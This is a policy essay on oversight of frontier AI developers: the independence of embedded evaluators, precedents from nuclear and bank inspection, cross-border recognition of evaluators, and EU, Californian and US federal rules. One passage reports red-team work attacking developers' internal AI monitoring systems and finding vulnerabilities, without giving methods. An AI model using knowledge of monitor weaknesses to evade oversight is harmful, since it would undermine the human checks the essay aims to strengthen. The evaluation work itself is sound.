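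An evaluator depends more on access once it has staff inside a developer, because losing the placement would mean losing months of accumulated knowledge as well as future reports. The developers discussed two precautions that could make this worse. One was to have company employees observe the embedded teams, which would discourage staff from speaking frankly. Reuters reported that METR has asked for private interviews instead. The other was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That is a fair way to protect trade secrets, but it would leave evaluators with no recent experience of how other companies handle the same risks.

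Evaluators can also drift into advising. Someone who finds a flaw in a monitoring system will naturally want to help fix it, and the developer's engineers may ask for that help. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and another three, with a Redwood employee, attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both. This work is valuable, but people who design the repairs should not later judge the monitoring. Goodfire's role at OpenAI includes debugging as well as monitoring training runs, so the boundary between evaluating and advising may already be unclear there.

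An evaluator who sees a serious danger ought to say what would reduce it, so a ban on all advice would be silly. Evaluators could instead log each recommendation and whether the developer adopted it, and publish a summary with their findings. Readers and second reviewers would then know which safeguards the evaluators had helped shape.

Another, simpler limit is the number of evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The experience of bank examiners offers some support for his argument. About 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one of its trading units lost around $6 billion, but The New York Times reported that none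 of them had been stationed in that unit. A team of six has to choose carefully where to look, and should publish a list of the areas it did not examine.

### Nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and corporate monitors

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are an even closer model for access. Federal rules require each plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

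Corporate monitors are closer to embedded evaluators in another respect, because they are private individuals and the company pays them. The table's example for banking is examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest national banks.

| | Rotation | Gifts | Social contact | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspector | Long-standing limit of seven years at one plant | Federal limit of $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source | Must avoid ties that would cast doubt on their objectivity | To the NRC, which publishes most inspection reports |
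| OCC bank examiner | The examiner in charge of a large bank moves on after about five years | Same federal limits; accepting a loan or gratuity from a bank they examine can be a crime | Must step aside where a personal relationship would raise doubts about impartiality | To the OCC; reports are confidential |
| Justice Department monitor | None; one monitor normally serves the whole term, often up to three years | No fixed sum, but the monitor may have no other financial interest in the company | Few detailed rules | To the department and the company; reports usually stay confidential |
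| Court-appointed monitor | Depends on the court's order | Depends on the court's order | Depends on the court's order | To the judge, often in public filings |

In all four cases, the overseer reports to a public authority that can act on the findings, and the company cannot dismiss the overseer. METR's team has neither advantage. It does have a stronger right to publish than bank examiners or most monitors, which matters more when no regulator receives the report. If Congress gave embedded evaluators a regulator to report to, it should also preserve their right to publish.

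The federal gift rules would be easy to copy, but they are stricter than they look. An evaluator who ate free $15 lunches in a developer's canteen would exceed the annual limit on her fourth day. Evaluators or their employers should pay for the evaluators' meals, and evaluators should skip company parties and trips. The NRC's approach to friendship is more realistic than a ban, since inspectors often live in the same small towns as the plant's workers. An AI evaluator with a close friend at the developer should likewise be kept only from evaluating that friend's work.

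Rotation is harder to copy. Seven years would be far too long in a field where models change every few months, but a short stay wastes the time it takes to learn a developer's systems. A six-person team could replace one member every three months. Each member would then serve 18 months, and the team would always include both newcomers and people who knew the company well. For five developers, this would occupy 30 evaluators at a time, equal to more than half of METR's full-time staff, and require 20 new ones a year.

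Each evaluator who leaves would also take knowledge of a developer's secrets into the field, so developers will probably resist fast rotation. They would have less reason to object if evaluators spent the first few months after a placement on work that involved no rival, such as training newcomers or reviewing their former team's reports.

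## Recognising overseers across borders

METR's embedded evaluators work at Anthropic in California, but people use the models they examine all over the world. If every government insisted on its own overseers, the same few experts would have to repeat the same tests under different rules. For example, if five jurisdictions each wanted a separate 20-day evaluation of one model, the evaluations would take 100 working days. If four of them accepted the first evaluation and each added five days of its own questions, the total would be 40.

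One jurisdiction can accept three things from another. It can accept a person's qualification, so that an auditor who qualified abroad may practise. It can accept an organisation's accreditation, so that a foreign firm doesn't have to prove its competence again. Or it can accept a finished report and use its findings, without deciding whether it would have admitted the people who wrote the report. Mutual recognition means both jurisdictions agree to do this for each other.

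### A person's qualification

The European Union has one of the most developed systems for recognising people. Its members have agreed on minimum training for seven professions, including doctors, nurses and architects, and recognition in these is close to automatic. Most other regulated professions go through a comparison:

1. The applicant sends proof of her qualification to the authority in the country where she wants to work.
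2. The authority compares her training with what it requires of its own applicants.
3. If it finds a substantial difference, it must consider whether her work experience makes up for it.
4. If a gap remains, it can require an aptitude test or up to three years of supervised practice. She can usually choose which.

The authority normally has to decide within three or four months. Automatic recognition is a long way off for AI because no two countries have agreed on how to train an evaluator. Comparing an applicant's qualifications with local requirements would work sooner. A lead auditor who had passed one country's exam on finding planted flaws might only have to show another country that she knew its law.

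An EU country that bars or restricts a health worker or a teacher of children must also alert all the others within three days. AI registers would need a similar system from the start, because an auditor struck off one register could otherwise apply to another.

The Washington Accord, which engineering bodies from six countries signed in 1989, is less ambitious. Its members accept one another's accredited engineering degrees, but an engineer who moves abroad still needs whatever licence the new country requires. Countries could recognise one another's training courses for evaluators in the same way, long before agreeing on a common licence.

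### An organisation's accreditation

A laboratory in Brazil can test a toy for lead and have a buyer in Germany trust the result, because of arrangements built by two international associations of accreditation bodies, ILAC and IAF. ILAC dealt with laboratories and inspectors, and IAF with certification bodies. The two merged at the start of 2026. For laboratories, the process works as follows:

1. A national accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and lists the exact tests it is competent to perform.
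2. Assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies examine the national body itself, partly by watching it assess laboratories.
3. If they are satisfied, the national body joins the arrangement, and the members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. They re-examine each member every few years.
4. The buyer accepts the laboratory's result without sending anyone to inspect it.

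A shared arrangement also saves a lot of negotiation. Each of the ten members of the international network of government AI institutes would join once, instead of the group needing 45 separate agreements between pairs.

The list of exact tests would be especially useful for AI. A country could accept a foreign firm's tests of AI hacking skill but refuse its tests on biological weapons if the firm had no accredited biologists.

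The arrangement binds accreditation bodies but not governments, so a regulator can still reject a foreign laboratory. It also depends on peer review, which worked badly for American audit firms before 2002. Assessors from other accreditation bodies might know very little about frontier models, even if they know a great deal about accreditation.

Laboratories partly solve this problem through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many of them and compares the results. For AI, an organiser could send the same model, with the same hidden flaw, to accredited evaluators in every member country. If one country's evaluators kept missing flaws that the others found, the other members would have good reason to look at how that country accredits people.

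### A finished report

American and European medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. They first agreed to do this in 1998, but the agreement never took full effect, and they tried again in 2014. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined each EU country's inspectorate and observed audits of them. It recognised the first eight in 2017 and the last of what were then 28 in July 2019.

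The FDA can now check a drug factory in Germany by requesting the latest German inspection report instead of sending its own staff. It decides whether to rely on the report and can still inspect the factory itself if it has concerns. It also still decides whether the medicine may be sold in the United States.

That division of work would suit AI well. One regulator could accept another's evidence about what a model can do and still reach a different conclusion about whether the risk is tolerable. But a developer may update a model several times a year, whereas a factory changes slowly between inspections. A regulator should therefore accept a report only for the version tested, and ask for a new one after any substantial change.

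Reports are probably the best place to start. Frontier evaluators hardly have any qualifications or accreditations to recognise, but they are already publishing reports.

### One-sided acceptance and a single roster

A jurisdiction can also accept foreign assessments without asking for anything in return. Britain still accepts the EU's CE safety mark on many products, although the EU does not accept Britain's equivalent. Unilateral recognition is quick, and the country can withdraw it at any time.

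One-sided recognition of foreign overseers would be most useful to countries that have no evaluators of their own, and so no recognition to offer in return under a mutual agreement. But their regulators would have no say over the foreign standards and might need some local tests. Kenya, for example, could learn little from an assessment in English about whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

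A more ambitious idea is a single international roster of overseers. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors work for the agency, but under the standard agreement the IAEA tells a country each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the country has 30 days to accept or refuse. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's head can take the matter to its governing board. Under a later protocol, a country is considered to have accepted an inspector unless it objects within three months.

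Countries can abuse their right to refuse inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. An AI roster with the same rule would let a government or a developer remove the people who knew its systems best. The roster should at least require written reasons for refusals and publish how many people each party has refused.

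### What European rules accept

Article 39 of the EU AI Act covers assessors from outside the EU, but it is of little use to frontier evaluators because it concerns notified bodies, which are organisations that EU countries approve to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A body from outside the EU can do this work if the EU has an agreement with its home country and the body either meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's requirements include independence from the company being assessed, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system.

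The EU has agreements on product testing with several countries, including the United States and Japan, but they cover only listed types of product, so negotiators would probably have to add AI. Even then, the AI Act puts general-purpose models under separate rules that do not use notified bodies, so a Californian evaluator could meet every requirement of Article 39 and still have no standing to assess a frontier model.

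The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, matters much more. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, the Act's term for the gravest dangers. Under the code, an evaluator is adequately qualified if it:

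- has significant expertise in the particular risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- has suitable information security;
- agrees to protect any confidential business information it needs to see.

The code also gives examples of suitable expertise for people on evaluation teams. These examples include a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method for the risk, and three years of work in a relevant field. The code doesn't require anyone to live in the EU or to apply to an authority.

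The EU is already open to foreign evaluators only because it lets the developer judge who is qualified. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, so it can question a developer's choice after it is made.

The developer's discretion is a particular problem because of an exception in the code. A developer may go without an external evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A reluctant developer could set its requirements so high that nobody met them. If the AI Office kept a list of evaluators it considered qualified for each risk, it could easily check whether any were available.

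### What California and Congress would accept

SB 813, California's law on designating IVOs, contains two clauses that could help assessors from elsewhere, though both apply only "to the extent practicable". One requires the state agency to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards, which the text on CalMatters does not limit to American ones. The other requires the agency to reduce duplication by allowing the use of reports, audits and assessments prepared to meet substantially similar requirements, as long as they also meet California's.

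The clause on reports offers less than it appears to. SB 813 does not require developers to have an audit, so a foreign audit has no compulsory Californian one to replace. The clause applies to a section that deals mainly with how organisations become IVOs. Most likely, an applicant would use it to submit, for example, a foreign accreditation body's assessment of its staff. This could save the applicant work, but it would not create a right to recognition, because the agency would still decide whether the assessment met California's requirements.

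The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act has no comparable clause. An organisation that California had designated or a foreign regulator had approved would still have to make a full application for a federal licence. The minimum requirements for assessments would have to take account of relevant best practices, so they might include methods from abroad. State attorneys general could opt in to receive IVOs' assessments, so reports could pass from the federal government to the states.

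The sponsors wanted uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The July bill would do this mostly by limiting state rules about outside audits of catastrophic risk. These limits would cover any new duty to obtain a certificate or give an auditor access. States could still set rules for their own purchases of AI, so California could probably refuse to buy a model that no state-designated IVO had assessed.

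Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered an earlier federal draft the best safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. As a compromise, Congress could set a minimum standard and recognise any state-designated IVO that met it. This would spare developers duplicate assessments without stopping states from going further. Recognition will matter more if Congress adopts the November outline, because stronger state laws would survive and a developer might have to meet both federal and state requirements.

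### What governments agreed in 2026

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most practical step so far towards letting one country use another's reports. Its advice on comparability separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and the same markers, but they may vary the prompts if the aim is to get the best performance out of each model.

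Evaluators should also use separate sets of questions for adjusting prompts and for the final score. The document suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. Otherwise, an evaluator could keep adjusting the prompts until they suited the scored questions, and the score would overstate what the model can do in general.

The advice on records would help a foreign regulator most. Evaluators should keep complete logs and note the model version, the exact code and settings, and which company was running the model, since the same model can perform differently on different companies' systems. If a regulator's own test gave a different result, it could use these records to work out why.

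According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026), agreement on good measurement should make evaluations more comparable, and the network will next focus particularly on AI agents. The document is a guide to doing one kind of test well, for anyone who wants to do it. It sets no minimum training or experience for evaluators, has no conflict-of-interest rules, and does not propose a register.

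Political leaders have asked for qualified evaluators without defining them. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement that Finland's president launched with Norway's prime minister on 21 September, calls for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by "qualified evaluators" with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and make sure every region can get trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification.

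Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the statement at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting in October, and experts from interested countries were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Those discussions would be a good place to define "qualified".

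Britain and France signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", where appropriate and in line with existing arrangements, but doesn't define the term. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would make it much easier for one country to use another's reports.

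BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

A single international roster looks unlikely for now. President Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. Most of the leading developers are American, so without US support an international body would have no power to get its listed evaluators inside those companies. Governments that already want to rely on one another's evaluators could start with a smaller arrangement among themselves.

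### One evaluator, two jurisdictions

Suppose that in 2029 a Californian non-profit is registered under AB 1405, the state's law on AI auditors. It has audited whether a developer followed its own published rules on biological weapons, and it tested the model as part of that audit. The developer now asks the non-profit to evaluate the same model under the EU code.

| From the Californian work | What carries over | What the evaluator must show or do again |
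|---|---|---|
| State registration | Nothing in law; it shows only that the evaluator disclosed its methods | That it meets the code's criteria |
| Staff's degrees and experience | The facts, since a PhD is the same PhD | That they fit each risk the EU evaluation covers |
| Test results | Those for the same model version, with full records | Any test affected by a later update or by different safeguards |
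| Written methods | Most of the text | That the tests measure what they should and that others could repeat them |
| Finding that the developer followed its rules | Useful background | Whether the model is dangerous, which is a different question |
| Statement of independence | The list of ties | That those ties are acceptable under the EU code |
| Security and confidentiality | The evaluator's systems and habits | A new agreement, if the old one restricts the evidence to the Californian audit |

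Registration under AB 1405 is the least useful credential for work under the EU code, because it covers audits of a company's controls, while the code calls for tests of the model. A California IVO designation would be somewhat better evidence that an overseer is qualified, because the state has to consider whether an IVO can assess the risks of an AI system. The designation would still have no legal force in the EU.

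Reusing the biology test results could save the most time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. If the evaluator followed the network's advice on records, it could probably show this from its files, but it would have to rerun the tests if it kept only the final scores.

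The non-profit evaluator might also lack the expertise to assess every risk. The EU code names four that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A team of biologists would be qualified to assess part of the first and perhaps none of the others. The non-profit would have to bring in specialists for the rest, or the developer would have to find other evaluators.

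The answer changes if the EU's AI Office, rather than the developer, requests the evaluation. Experts appointed by the Commission must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An evaluator that had just taken a fee from the developer would have trouble meeting that test, even if its biologists were highly qualified. An evaluator that the developer could use under the EU code might therefore be unacceptable to the regulator, even with the same staff and results.

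### When the independence rules differ

California's SB 813 and the EU's code use very similar language about independence. The code expects an external evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. SB 813 also rules out operational and management dependence, but it omits the word "financial" and expressly allows payment from the developer at market rates.

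In practice the difference may be small. The EU code doesn't say that an ordinary fee creates dependence, and an evaluator with many clients could take one without relying on it. But a Californian IVO that earns 60% of its income from one developer might satisfy SB 813 and fail under the EU code. The FRONTIER Act differs from both by requiring independence from the AI industry as a whole.

Differences in waiting periods cause similar problems. A researcher who left the developer 14 months ago could join an audit in California, but a country with a two-year rule might then reject the whole report because she had worked on it. If the evaluator knew about the longer rule in advance, it could give her an advisory role instead.

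Countries could deal with this without identical rules if every evaluator published one standard statement of its income by source and its staff's shareholdings, past jobs and any talks about future jobs, with dates and amounts. Each regulator could then apply its own rule to the same facts. An evaluator that expected several countries to use its report would follow the strictest rule from the start.

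### Clearances, passports and trade secrets

A qualified evaluator may still not be allowed to see the evidence. Some AI tests concerning nuclear or biological weapons draw on classified information. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so a French biologist whose credentials are recognised in every country could still be barred from seeing a classified American test.

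The easiest solution is for each government's own institute to run the classified part and share the result, or at least a level of concern, with allied governments. The British and American institutes have tested models together before release. A foreign regulator would have to take such a result largely on trust, so its report should state which conclusions depend on evidence it did not see.

An overseer's nationality can be a problem even when no state secrets are involved. US export rules treat showing certain controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to her country, even if she is in the United States, so a developer may need a government licence before showing it to her. Evaluators should ask about this before they choose a team, because replacing a specialist halfway through could delay the work by weeks.

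Protecting trade secrets during an audit can make the resulting report less useful to foreign regulators. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require compliance auditors to review documents on its premises and forbid them to copy records or take notes. These restrictions may be necessary for auditors to get any access, but a European regulator could then receive a conclusion with very little of the evidence behind it. The bill doesn't provide for sharing unredacted reports with foreign authorities.

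Medicines regulators had to solve the same problem. In 2017 the FDA and its EU counterparts agreed on terms that let the FDA share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. AI regulators could make a similar promise of confidentiality, and a developer should find it easier to trust a regulator bound by one than several new teams of outside evaluators.

Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about evaluations but withhold details such as dangerous test data, which could help an attacker or leak into a model's training. UK AISI calls this selective disclosure. It works for publication, but a regulator deciding whether to trust a foreign test of a model's biological skill may need to see some of the withheld questions. Governments should exchange these through a secure channel and keep them out of the public repository.

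### Shopping for the easiest register

Mutual recognition gives evaluators a reason to qualify wherever the rules are loosest, and it gives weak candidates more chances to pass. A candidate who finds half of all planted flaws has about a 17% chance of passing an exam that requires finding seven out of ten. If five countries ran separate exams like this and accepted one another's certificates, the candidate could try all five and would have a 61% chance of passing at least one. With 20 flaws in each exam and the same 70% pass mark, the chance would still be 26%. These figures assume that, for a candidate of a given ability, the result of one exam doesn't affect the chance of passing another.

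If countries do not share application results, an unqualified candidate can apply in several until one approves them by mistake, even if none of the countries is lenient. Members should therefore share failed applications as well as removals, and limit how often anyone may apply across the whole group.

A lenient country would make the problems of cross-border recognition much worse. EU rules on medical devices let a manufacturer choose an approval body in any member country and then sell throughout the Union. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on ones that had harmed patients, and found approval bodies that seemed willing to approve it. The EU responded by sending joint teams from the Commission and other countries to examine these bodies, and the number of approval bodies fell.

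If the EU recognised every American state's register of AI overseers, a developer looking for an easy evaluation might hire someone from the state with the weakest rules, and the EU would have agreed in advance to accept the result. Careful evaluators in stricter states would lose work.

Recognition should therefore come with inspections. Each country could have the right to examine a sample of the others' admission files and to have a second team repeat part of a recognised evaluation. The FDA kept a similar right to inspect factories itself. Each country should also be able to suspend recognition of another country's evaluators for one type of test without leaving the arrangement.

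A common minimum standard would help, but countries might set it at the level the least demanding of them would accept. It would be better for a few countries with strong requirements to recognise one another's evaluators first, and admit other countries when they can show that their evaluators find the same flaws.

### International standards, or one state first?

The Business Software Alliance thinks California should not have set up its own scheme. In its August letter, it argued that AI crosses borders, so assurance standards should be compatible with international ones, and noted that the main international committee on AI standards had already published more than 20 standards. In its view, SB 813's instruction to align with existing standards was too weak, because the agency could still adopt its own criteria without explaining why California needed them. The Alliance wanted the state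 to use established accreditation instead.

This position has a lot of merit. If ten jurisdictions each define sufficient expertise differently, a small non-profit will spend much of its time on applications, and only large consulting firms will be able to afford to apply everywhere. The Alliance also fairly objects to the word "practicable", which an agency could use to excuse almost any difference.

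But the Alliance's plan depends on standards that mostly do not exist. The published standards closest to AI audit mainly cover how a company manages AI, not how to test models. A new international standard typically takes about three years to develop, which is a long time given how fast models' abilities are growing. Companies that might be assessed also help write international standards, and any that wanted to avoid assessment would benefit from a delay.

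Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, defended moving first by saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, in his Senate office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A first scheme also produces evidence. Nobody knows yet how many organisations would apply, which tests separate good evaluators from bad ones, or how much it costs to check. A few years of Californian results could help an international committee write a much better standard.

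A jurisdiction that moves first risks making a temporary scheme permanent, which others then have to work around. California can reduce this risk when it writes its criteria before January 2028. It could use existing international standards for the requirements that change slowly, such as confidentiality, record-keeping and the handling of conflicts, and add a practical test for each type of risk. It should write the general standard and the practical tests separately, so that a foreign evaluator that already met the standard would need to take only the relevant test, and another country could adopt that test without adopting California's law.
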